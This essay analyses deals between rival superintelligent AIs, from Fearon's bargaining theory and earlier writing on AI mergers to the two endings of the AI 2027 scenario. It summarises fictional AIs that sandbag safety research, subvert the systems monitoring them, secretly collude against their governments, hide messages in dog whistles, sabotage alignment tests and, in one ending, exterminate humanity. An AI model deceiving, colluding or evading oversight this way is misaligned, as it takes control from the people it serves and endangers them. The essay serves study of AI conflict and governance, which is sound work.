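# Deals between rival superintelligent AIs in AI 2027 and related scenarios

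## How bargaining between AI systems was analysed before 2025

A deal between rival AIs is an agreement in which two or more AI systems with different goals divide resources or power instead of fighting over them. The idea is central to *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The forecast has two endings, and in both, rival AIs make such a deal, partly without the knowledge of the humans they serve. Political scientists had earlier developed the theory behind these deals to explain why states go to war, and a handful of writers applied similar reasoning to AI, mostly between 2008 and 2020.

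In this literature, a superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers intended. An AI's principal is the person, company or government it should act for. A loyal AI bargains for its principal roughly as a lawyer bargains for a client, but a misaligned AI may bargain for itself, in which case its principal is not a party to the deal.

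### Why costly wars are a puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two sides in a dispute, both knowing they will lose something by fighting, do not agree beforehand on terms that each prefers to war. He thought most other political scientists had skipped this question.

Fearon's model represents the thing in dispute as a line from 0 to 1. A point x on the line is side A's share, and side B gets the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A loses cA and B loses cB from the fighting, measured on the same scale as the prize. War is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers any share above p − cA to war, and B prefers peace as long as A's share is below p + cB. Both sides prefer any division between those two points to fighting, and Fearon called that stretch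 the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total losses that the two sides avoid by not fighting.

Suppose A has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war against B, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. War is then worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to A and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to B. These values are the disagreement point, which is what each side expects to get if there is no deal. A will refuse any share below 0.7, and B will refuse to let A have more than 0.9. Any share for A between 0.7 and 0.9 leaves both better off than war. B, the weaker side, therefore keeps between a tenth and three tenths of the prize, because it might win and because A would suffer losses in beating it.

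Fearon's argument needs three fairly weak assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The prize must be divisible finely enough for some split to fall inside the range. And neither side can prefer gambling, so each must like a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon thought that nearly all state leaders met this last condition, with Hitler as a possible exception. The condition is less safe to assume for AIs, whose goals could be stranger. An AI that cared only about near-total control would prefer an 80 per cent chance of the whole prize to a guaranteed 90 per cent of it, and no bargain in the range would satisfy it.

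### How bargains fail

If a deal better than war almost always exists, wars need explaining. Fearon found three explanations consistent with rational leaders: private information, commitment problems and indivisible goods. He put little weight on indivisible goods.

Private information means that each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. In Fearon's illustration, two players can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. At even odds, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. If each player is certain of victory, fighting looks worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. Smaller disagreements can also rule out a deal. In the earlier example, where A has an 80 per cent chance of winning, if B rates its own chances at 0.5 when they are really 0.2, war looks worth 0.7 to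 A and 0.4 to B. That adds up to more than the whole prize, so there is no bargaining range. The range disappears once B's estimate of its own chances reaches 0.4.

Two rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate of who would win, a principle that Fearon took from the economist John Harsanyi. But they can't easily share that information by talking, because each side gets better terms by seeming stronger than it is, so neither has reason to believe what the other says. Offering real proof can also backfire, because a state that shows how it plans to win gives its enemy the chance to spoil the plan.

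A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when both agree exactly on who is stronger. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings, the usual remedy in game theory, do not help, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed and cannot retaliate.

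The gunslingers' problem is the advantage of striking first. Suppose A is more likely to win if A attacks first than if B does. Peace holds only if each side's share is large enough to keep it from attacking, and the share each side needs rises as surprise becomes more valuable. If war does each side damage equal to 0.1 of what is at stake, no division keeps both from attacking once A's probabilities of winning in the two cases differ by more than 0.2. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages alone had caused many wars. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the offensive, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of divisions both sides would accept, which makes every other obstacle to a deal worse.

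He worried more about shifts in power. For example, two sides, A and B, that are equally powerful today might share a prize of 1 every year. Both value each year's prize at 90 per cent of the previous year's, which makes the whole stream worth 10. A war would impose a one-time loss of 1 on each side, and the winner would take the stream. Next year, A's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and stay there.

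- If B fights today, it can expect half of 10, less the cost of 1, which is 4.
- If the two shared every year's prize equally, each would get 5, so both would prefer that to war.
- From next year, though, A will be strong enough to demand 0.9 of each prize, and B will give in because fighting would then bring it no more than the remaining 0.1 a year.
- That future is worth 0.9 to B today. Even if A hands over the whole of this year's prize as a sweetener, B's total is 1.9.

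B therefore attacks. Under Fearon's general formula, B attacks whenever δp₂ − p₁ is larger than cB(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later and δ is the yearly discount factor, 0.9 here. B attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once A is stronger, not because it fears an attack or because anyone has misjudged anything. Fearon noted that one way to avoid war is for the rising side to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, much as European powers used to "compensate" one another with territory.

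The same situation arises in AI competition whenever one developer or one AI is pulling ahead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong essay, applied Fearon's causes of war to states and concluded that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as advanced AI approaches.

Indivisible goods are prizes that the parties cannot split. Fearon's example is the Spanish throne, over which France and Prussia quarrelled before their war of 1870. He was sceptical of indivisibility as an explanation for war because parties can usually pay one another off, trade one issue against another or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A lottery, for example, can divide an indivisible prize by giving each side a chance of winning it,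 but the loser then has to accept the result.

### Choosing a point in the range

Every share from 0.7 to 0.9 is better than war for both A and B, but they disagree about which to pick because what one gains the other loses. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such cases. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

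In the running example, A gains x − 0.7 and B gains 0.9 − x, so the rule picks the x that maximises (x − 0.7) × (0.9 − x). A share of 0.75 for A gives 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075, while a share of 0.8 gives the maximum, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If B's cost of war doubles to 0.2, fighting becomes worth nothing to B, the range widens to run from 0.7 to 1, and the solution moves to 0.85. The party that would suffer more from a breakdown gets less. In this model the solution is always p + (cB − cA)/2, which equals A's chance of victory exactly when the two costs are equal.

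Nash derived his rule from four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet: the parties waste nothing, parties in identical positions get identical treatment, the units used to measure each party's satisfaction do not affect the result, and neither does removing options the parties would not have chosen. The rule is therefore more a standard of fairness than a forecast of what bargainers will do. In Fearon's model of shifting power, for instance, A makes a demand that B can only accept or fight, so A takes the entire surplus.

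### From states and firms to AIs

*trade or merge?* (Wei Dai, 2008), a message to a mailing list on the future of AI, was an early application to AI and compared two ways for corporations to cooperate. If they trade, they must haggle, enforce contracts and miss some opportunities, because neither knows everything the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, the losses that arise because people inside a large organisation pursue their own ends. Dai suggested that two AIs would face the same choice and find merging much more attractive. By merging he meant something like creating a third AI to pursue goals on behalf of both. An AI designed for that purpose need not have private ends of its own, which would remove the main drawback of a corporate merger.

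The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the wider question to many more readers with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). One chapter covers multipolar scenarios, which AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines as those in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Bostrom thought such a world might not stay divided, because one AI might gain a decisive advantage in a later technological leap, or the rivals might unify by treaty. Either route could lead to a "singleton", his word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom had listed problems that such an agency could solve but separate powers might not. They included arms races, which are costly even when no war follows, and a race to colonise space that would burn up the resources at stake. These are Fearon's war costs on a larger scale, and they give rival superintelligences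 a strong reason to settle. The obstacle, as with ordinary treaties, is compliance, though Bostrom thought advanced AI might make monitoring and enforcement easier.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog *Slate Star Codex*, named the merger and popularised it in his essay "The Hour I First Believed". Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* notes that the publication date, 1 April 2018, allowed him to say he had been joking. Most of the essay concerns cooperation across many universes, but later writers took up a passage that involves only one, which LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes at length. In that passage, humans have built an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy have built one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet.

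Alexander's reasons why the paperclip and thumbtack AIs would not fight are close to Fearon's. Each might lose everything, military spending takes resources away from making paperclips and thumbtacks, victory could leave the winner weak enough for a third party to attack, and a desperate loser might wreck the universe out of spite. He added one reason that does not apply to states, which is that both AIs might predict the outcome so well that fighting would settle nothing. They could split the universe in half or, if they trusted each other, agree to a values handshake, in which they rewrite themselves into a single AI with both sets of values, weighted by strength. If the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the thumbtack AI 40 per cent, their joint successor pursues a 60–40 mix. Unlike a partition, this lets the successor use each resource for whichever product it suits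 best, and it presents outsiders with a united front.

In Fearon's terms, the bargaining range runs from p − cA to p + cB, so a weight equal to p, the chance of victory, falls inside it whenever war would do any harm. This weight matches the Nash solution only if war would hurt both sides equally. If the thumbtack AI had more to lose from a war, it would get less than 40 per cent under Nash's rule.

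A "60–40 mix" of goals is also technically harder to specify than it sounds. Suppose a unit of matter makes either one paperclip or one thumbtack, and the successor maximises 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks. It will make only paperclips, because every unit of matter scores higher that way. To get a 60–40 division of resources, the parties have to write the joint goal differently, for example as 0.6 times the logarithm of the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of thumbtacks, so that each additional item of one kind counts for less. Two AIs handing their future to a successor would have to get such details right the first time.

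Alexander's story avoids two reasons that bargains fail. Private information is not a problem because the story assumes that both AIs know the odds and agree on them. Broken promises are not a problem because both AIs have become the successor, so neither is left to break one. This works only if each AI can check that the other has really rewritten itself and has not kept a hidden copy, which Alexander assumes by making it a condition that the AIs trust each other.

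### Dai's argument about cheap coordination

Dai returned to the subject in 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, which asked what merging would mean for humans. He argued that AIs would probably coordinate much more easily and on a larger scale than people can, for example by combining their utility functions, the mathematical descriptions of their goals. They could do this by editing themselves in a way the other side can verify or, with much the same result, by jointly building a successor with the compromise goals.

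Dai drew two conclusions from the possibility that AIs could merge. The first was a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that humans could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves by law. The same law would protect human property, Hanson argued, much as it protects pensioners who no longer have skills to sell. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves, so the protection that humans hoped to share might never exist. The second conclusion concerned the aim of many safety researchers to make AIs corrigible, meaning that humans can shut them down or change them. A corrigible AI seemingly could not merge with one that is not, since the merged system would either accept human correction or refuse it. If merging gives AIs an advantage, then a corrigible AI starts at a disadvantage against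 one that is not.

In the comments under the post, one reader disagreed and thought that enforcement was the lesser problem. In this reader's view, cooperation mostly fails because the parties cannot agree on how to split the gains, although AIs that could establish common knowledge of who would win a war might avoid fighting one. The reply gave an example that illustrates Powell's point. Suppose country A would win a war against country B nine times in ten, and the war would cost each country $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if nobody can enforce the result, A will attack anyway whenever it loses the roll, which raises B's chance of being conquered from 90 to 99 per cent.

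Another commenter doubted that AIs would have explicit utility functions to combine, since their goals might be tangled up inside a neural network. They also suspected that promises could be harder to enforce on software than on people, because a person has a body that the police can find, while a program can copy itself anywhere. The doubt about utility functions seems to fit the systems that companies later built, which are neural networks whose goals nobody can simply read off. It weakens the idea of two AIs averaging their utility functions, but it matters less for a joint successor, because the parties need only agree on what to build and be able to check that they have built it.

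The comment closest to *AI 2027* drew a historical analogy. European powers constantly fought one another but still divided Africa and much of Asia among themselves more or less peacefully. The commenter expected humans to be in the position of the colonised. AIs with different designs, goals and owners, explicitly told to compete, might compete fiercely and still reach an arrangement that excluded their owners.

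### Kokotajlo, Clifton and the research programme on conflict

Daniel Kokotajlo took a more pessimistic view in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). He worried that agents who choose purely by expected consequences have a reason to bind themselves to demands as early as possible, before they have thought the matter through, and that two such agents can lock themselves into a disaster. The ability to make binding commitments keeps a deal from failing in Fearon's model, but it becomes dangerous when each side uses it alone.

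Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, and Alexander both helped write *AI 2027*, and they presented it together at its launch on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. Both had already written about deals between rival superintelligences. One had taken an optimistic view, describing a merger seven years before the forecast, and the other had taken a pessimistic view, describing a way in which bargaining could go wrong. This does not establish that either essay served as a template for the forecast's endings.

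The most systematic early work came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that aims to prevent very bad outcomes from advanced technology. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out a research agenda for avoiding conflict between transformative AI systems, meaning systems that could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Clifton drew on international relations, game theory, behavioural economics and machine learning. He adopted Fearon's account of preventive war, in which a power that expects to decline may attack even when both sides know everything relevant and the stakes are easy to divide. He treated failure to cooperate as a real possibility that technical and governance researchers should prepare for, whereas Alexander and Dai had mostly asked how well superintelligences might cooperate.

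The Center on Long-Term Risk's later article *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* described failed bargaining among several AI systems as an existential risk and asked who could prevent it. It suggested that developers might be well placed to do so and used a toy model to examine whether they would act without prompting, but warned that its models were illustrative and did not support firm conclusions. Other researchers studied cooperation more generally. GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* summarises a paper on situations, from driving on a motorway to keeping the peace, in which agents could make one another better off but struggle to do so. That paper inspired the work of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the area.

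Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same bargaining model to humans and AIs, and argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between them. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do and cannot read its inner workings, and the two sides analyse information differently. Together with Dai's argument, this suggests that if AIs can inspect and bind one another better than humans can inspect and bind AIs, deals between AIs will be the easiest to make. Neither argument is based on evidence from actual systems, and this advantage depends on how good AIs turn out to be at verifying one another.

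After 2023, researchers could observe how AI agents behaved, whereas before they had reasoned about ideal maximisers. Companies were connecting large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to tools and letting them act and negotiate. By June 2024 the Center on Long-Term Risk had a separate agenda for empirical measurement. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, Lewis Hammond and colleagues published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They sorted the dangers into miscoordination, conflict and collusion (unwanted cooperation between AIs), and listed information asymmetries and commitment problems, Fearon's two main causes of war, among the factors that make those dangers worse.

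## The two AI-to-AI deals in AI 2027 (April 2025)

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about rival superintelligences, set over the next few years, in which an American company and a Chinese one race to build more capable AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had worked in AI safety research; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' material in a livelier style.

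They wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They started from the present and wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and began again, many times. According to the introduction to *AI 2027*, they also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of role-playing war game, and comments from more than 100 people.

*AI 2027* has two endings, a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The authors wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome, so its deal is closer to what they expected. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful result from the same starting point. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a note that this was harder, because they were now steering towards a good outcome from a difficult position. The slowdown ending's deal also solves a problem in the plot, China's misaligned superintelligence,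 which the short summary on the *AI 2027* website calls the main obstacle to a good future. *AI 2027* recommends neither ending, and it compares guessing at the strategy of such AIs to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

### The vote in October 2027

AI 2027 uses two fictional companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China, to avoid singling out real ones. In the scenario, China steals one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027, and by the autumn DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain.

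OpenBrain's best model by then is Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. Hundreds of thousands of copies work together, and as a group they want to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. They care almost nothing for what humans want, although Kokotajlo and Lifland think it quite plausible that a real AI of this kind would care somewhat.

Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain. Agent-3, an older model that monitors it, finds warning signs. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if they had been putting effort into doing it badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to.

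This evidence is not proof, but a whistleblower leaks the concerns to the *New York Times*, and the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The worried researchers want to stop, while others argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give up America's lead. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending.

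### The race ending

Agent-4, still in use, designs Agent-5. Agent-4 has a messy set of drives and has not worked out which are its real goals, so it gives Agent-5 one simpler goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. By mid-2028 Agent-5 is far better than the best humans in every field. It advises most senior American officials and has completely subverted the system that should monitor it.

Only DeepCent-2, the Chinese model, understands what is going on. It recognises Agent-5's behaviour because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, but its goals are somewhat different, so the two have to reach an agreement. They agree to support each other's interests against the humans. AI 2027 gives no terms for this pact and does not explain how the AIs make it unobserved or what would stop either from breaking it. Exposure would threaten both, which perhaps gives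 each a reason to keep quiet about the other.

Both AIs then push their own side to arm. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using DeepCent's models to build drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike, and promises to supply matching weapons within a few months. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America. The American commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop, and both countries create special economic zones where AI runs the factories with little bureaucracy. By the end of 2028, these zones are producing a million robots a month.

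AI 2027 does not say whether the two AIs planned the arms race together, but both gain from it. Each gets control of weapons and factories that a calmer government might have kept from it, and the fear of war makes humans more willing to sign a peace treaty.

The treaty comes in 2029. The AIs propose that a single new AI, Consensus-1, replace them both, and they design it and its hardware together. Officially, its goal will be for America, China and everyone else to flourish. America replaces Agent-5 with Consensus-1 in a public ceremony under international monitoring, and China follows a similar procedure.

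*AI 2027* calls the treaty "a sham". The AIs have made a real compromise to avoid fighting each other, but it is between their own goals. It closely resembles the values handshake that Alexander described in 2018. Consensus-1 inherits the values of both AIs and has no rival left to check it.

Consensus-1 waits a long time by human standards before attacking, because its victory becomes more certain as it gathers power. Meanwhile, most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and many people conclude that the AIs are safe. In mid-2030, when the remaining humans get in the way of its factories, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

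Agent-5 had been just as patient. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that it cares far more about reliability than speed. If it colonised space a few years later, it would lose only a small fraction of the resources it could eventually reach, but if a takeover failed, it could lose everything. Such an AI prefers a safe share to a gamble, as Fearon's argument requires, so it has a reason to settle with its rival.

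Agent-4 takes no part in the final deal, but its goals survive. Consensus-1 serves Agent-5 and Agent-5's Chinese counterpart, and Agent-5 exists to serve Agent-4. After 2030 the Earth becomes Agent-4's idea of a utopia, covered in datacenters, laboratories and particle colliders that produce impressive research. Bioengineered creatures, which are to humans what corgis are to wolves, sit in office-like settings all day and approve of the results, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

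This outcome requires Agent-4 to build its interests into Agent-5, and Agent-5 to then build them into Consensus-1 while a rival helps with the design. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that the utopia also reflects the Chinese AI's goals, but they left out the details because these did not seem important. Readers cannot tell how the two AIs divided the future, or what DeepCent's AI got for agreeing to its own replacement.

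### The slowdown ending

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate. Researchers question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then builds a new line of models, beginning with Safer-1, which reasons in plain English so that people can read its thoughts. By April 2028 the line has reached Safer-4, a superintelligence that has the goals its developers intended. It answers to the Oversight Committee, which by then consists of technology executives and government officials, including the President.

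The President has also merged the leading American AI projects into OpenBrain, which gives it five times as much computing power as DeepCent. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but cannot slow down without falling further behind. China's leaders choose a safety method that seems likely to work and would not take much time, but it fails, and DeepCent-2 turns out to be misaligned.

In July 2028, while the two governments are negotiating, DeepCent-2 secretly makes Safer-4 an offer. It admits that it is completely misaligned, but in a way it could deny if the Americans told Beijing. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that it might hide euphemisms and dog whistles in its public writing, which Safer-4 would understand and humans would not. DeepCent-2 wants to keep accumulating power, computing hardware and certain kinds of information forever. It does not care about China, and it asks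 what Safer-4 would give it in return for its cooperation.

Safer-4 replies that its own training succeeded and that it will one day help America and its allies settle the universe, although its masters are not yet ambitious enough to want this. It is bargaining for what it expects its masters to want later.

Safer-4 gets the property rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest, because Safer-4 and America are stronger. AI 2027 gives no percentages, but Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the AIs settle the exact split through something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than ordinary haggling. DeepCent-2 has little interest in the Earth, so it lets Safer-4 do almost anything there. If Safer-4 wants to overthrow the Chinese government and install an American puppet state, DeepCent-2 will agree in return for "an extra few percent" of the resources.

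This trade is possible because the two AIs value things differently, which Fearon's simple model leaves out. Suppose they had first given 80 per cent of space to Safer-4 and 20 per cent to DeepCent-2. If Safer-4 then gives up 3 per cent in exchange for China, DeepCent-2 has 23 per cent and has lost nothing it cares about. Safer-4 still has 77 per cent, and its principals gain control of a country that matters more to them than a small share of distant space. Both AIs gain at the expense of the Chinese government, which has no say in the deal.

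Neither AI trusts the other, so they agree to design Consensus-1 together and make enforcing their agreement its first duty. They also draft a public treaty between the two countries as a decoy. The machinery that enforces the treaty also secretly enforces the deal between the AIs. The treaty gives both governments nearly everything they want. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy, while Safer-4 accurately reports the whole conversation to the White House. Both governments agree to the treaty.

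The White House therefore joins the treaty knowing that China's AI has betrayed China. The public in both countries welcomes the peace. The American Vice President, who was far behind in the polls in March, easily wins the presidential election in November.

Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China. When the government tries to suppress them, its AI systems sabotage the effort. Drones assist a bloodless coup, and democratic elections follow. The superintelligences on both sides have been planning this for years. Similar events take place in other countries, and much of the world joins a federal government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

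### How the two deals compare

In both endings, a public peace treaty between America and China conceals a private agreement between AIs.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 |
| Alignment | Both misaligned | Safer-4 loyal to the American Oversight Committee; DeepCent-2 misaligned |
| What they divide | The whole future, through a successor that mixes their goals; shares not stated | Resources in space, most of them for Safer-4, which also gets a free hand on Earth |
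| Whom they betray | Both governments and the rest of humanity | The Chinese government |
| What the governments hear | Both hear that Consensus-1 will serve everyone | Washington hears everything; Beijing hears only the decoy treaty |
| Result | Consensus-1 wipes out humanity in 2030 | A coup in China around 2030 and a world government under American control |

The slowdown ending goes better for humans because one of the bargaining AIs is loyal to a small committee of them. Everyone else depends on that committee's goodwill. *AI 2027* acknowledges this in its website summary, which says the committee "thankfully" uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world. The summary describes the bargain with DeepCent-2 as a favourable deal for the United States and does not mention the coup.

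### Why America cannot warn China

America tries to warn China at a summit in June 2028, a month before the deal. Safer-4 advises some of the American delegates through earpieces, and the Chinese delegates have laptops connected to DeepCent-2, so in practice the AIs steer both sides. Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned.

The American diplomats pass this on and offer to prove it if China gives them access to DeepCent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. China's leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer tests designed by Safer-4 that China could run in its own datacenters. China has its older models build and run the tests, and the results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests and ask how long it has effectively been in charge of security at those datacenters,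 but the discussion gets no further.

China's leaders are wrong but not foolish. Fearon's point about private information applies here. America would like China to shut down its best AI whether or not that AI is misaligned, so Beijing learns little when America urges it to do so. Convincing evidence would have to come from a source that neither America nor DeepCent-2 could tamper with, and China seems to have no such source by June.

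In the same ending, OpenBrain exposes Agent-4 by isolating old copies of it and asking them all the same questions. China could perhaps have done something similar before it let DeepCent-2 guard its datacenters.

DeepCent-2's admission in July does not help, because humans must rely on Safer-4 to interpret the hidden messages, and Beijing does not trust Safer-4. Kokotajlo and Lifland also consider whether superhuman AIs could invent reliable lie detectors for people, so that American officials could repeat their warning while connected to one. But China would not trust a detector built by American AIs, and someone might have rigged a Chinese one to make truthful Americans look like liars.

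By July America also has less reason to warn Beijing. A successful warning in June would have removed a dangerous rival, but after the deal it would deprive America of a favourable treaty and a chance to control China. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat the warning as a problem of proof and do not discuss whether the White House would still want Beijing to know.

### The deals that humans fail to make

Human leaders have several chances to make their own deal. In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind by November 2027. China's leader fears that America could use advanced AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have persuaded him that the AIs themselves may be dangerous. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause development, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?",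 and he lets the race continue. They misjudge their disagreement point by assuming that America will win without a deal, when Agent-5 will.

In the slowdown ending, the two countries have AIs of similar ability in December 2027, but China fears that America's advantage in computing power will soon give it an insurmountable lead. It wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if America refuses. This is Fearon's problem of shifting power. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and a regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. *AI 2027* lists four ways to check that neither side is cheating:

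- Spies, hackers and satellites could look for large training runs, but a country might hide one on a well-guarded server.
- Both sides could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm it. This is the easiest arrangement to check, but it is extremely costly, and each side would still expect the other to keep a few hidden clusters. A cluster with 5 per cent of the original computing power could do research at roughly 5 per cent of the original speed.
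- Devices attached to the chips could report what the chips are doing. The AIs think this could work if each country helped to design the other's devices, supervised their installation and allowed regular inspections.
- Officials could answer questions under improved lie detectors, although politicians have little wish to see such machines in wide use.

In AI 2027, the main obstacle is political. Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is convinced that the technology would expose cheating, whatever its engineers think. Both governments do nothing, and America tightens its chip export controls. Two months later Safer-3, the forerunner of Safer-4, sets out a compromise that would give each side most of what it wants. The President chooses to race for victory instead, reasoning that China may not go to war and that, if it does, he can probably make a deal before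 the war turns nuclear.

In July 2028 the same two governments accept a treaty that requires them to replace their chips under international monitoring. AI 2027 attributes the change to the AIs' compelling case for verification, unease about the speed of progress and public support for a deal. Both governments have also come to rely on advisers that want the treaty for their own reasons. An agreement the previous December therefore does not look impossible, especially since the AIs already thought that reporting devices on chips could work.

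Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026 that Larsen and his colleagues, who wrote AI 2027, were recommending a deal between the governments of all the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by America and China. Rodriguez and Cox describe the team's follow-up scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the two countries make such a deal and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040.

### What the story assumes

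The authors mostly state the conditions that make their AI-to-AI deals possible, and argue for few of them.

- Superintelligences bargain efficiently. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 supposedly do better than human diplomats because they carry no emotion or historical baggage. Fearon's causes of war do not depend on emotion, though, and the story does not explain how the two AIs agree on who is stronger.
- A share of the resources is enough. DeepCent-2 settles for the smaller part of space, so the authors must be assuming that it is not the kind of AI that would gamble on near-total control.
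- Shares follow power. Safer-4 gets most of space because its side is stronger, and the authors do not consider any other rule for dividing it.
- Trust is unnecessary. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 can do without it only if they can build a successor that both are able to check. The pact of 2028 in the race ending has no such safeguard, so there the AIs must be relying on their common interest in deceiving humans.
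- Humans cannot see or block the deal. In the race ending this is true of everyone, but in the slowdown ending it is true only of Beijing, because the White House hears the terms and could refuse them. The AIs also need a way to communicate. When OpenBrain isolates copies of Agent-4, they manage to coordinate only on the simplest lie, that their research is too complicated for humans to understand. Neither government tries to keep Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 apart in the same way, and both bring their AIs to the summit.

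## A jointly built successor as the guarantee of a deal

Rival superintelligences would have no court or police force to make them keep a promise. Fearon illustrates this problem with two gunslingers who cannot make peace because there is no sheriff to stop either from shooting the other in the back. In *AI 2027*, the rival AIs solve it by jointly building a successor that enforces their deal. Both endings of the scenario depend on this solution, which Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in only four paragraphs, in Appendix P.

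### How the mechanism works

The slowdown ending shows the plan in most detail. It has five steps.

1. The two AIs agree on terms.
2. They design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce those terms. This duty overrides any later order and any later attempt to retrain it.
3. They design chips that can run only this AI, and chip factories switch to making them.
4. Both countries replace their old chips in stages, timed to finish together, while international monitors confirm that each side is really doing it.
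5. Once most of the chips on both sides run the new AI, it hunts for any datacentres that either side has hidden.

The monitors don't have to find every chip. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that either side could easily hide a few datacentres, but most of each country's infrastructure runs Consensus-1, which has a duty to expose them. A government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war against its own machines, so neither side needs to trust the other.

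Appendix P assumes that anyone who can align a superintelligence to a specification, the developer's document on how its AI should behave, can also align one to a treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this is impossible today but will be easy once someone has learned to align superintelligences at all. They expect replacing the chips to be harder.

The premise seems right, since enforcing a treaty is one of many goals an AI could have. The rivals could also test drafts of Consensus-1 and revise its specification after seeing how they behave. OpenBrain works this way in the slowdown ending, where it arrives at Safer-2, its first aligned model, by training many misaligned ones, reading their thoughts and trying again. But the rivals could not correct Consensus-1 after releasing it, so any mistake in the treaty would last as long as the treaty. If America could retrain Consensus-1, DeepCent-2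 could not treat it as a guarantee. Dai made a similar point in 2019 when he argued that an AI that accepts human correction could not merge with one that refuses it.

Appendix P allows for two kinds of successor. One pursues a compromise between the parties' interests, as in the race ending, which makes it a values handshake. The other only enforces a treaty, as in the slowdown ending, and the story is vague about what then happens to the AIs that made the deal. The new chips can run only Consensus-1 in July 2028, but by August they can run any "treaty-compliant" AI, and a descendant of Safer-4 is still giving people advice in 2029. The looser rule is more practical, because both countries will want AIs for work other than enforcing a treaty. It is also harder to implement, because the chips must distinguish compliant AIs from non-compliant ones instead of recognising a single program.

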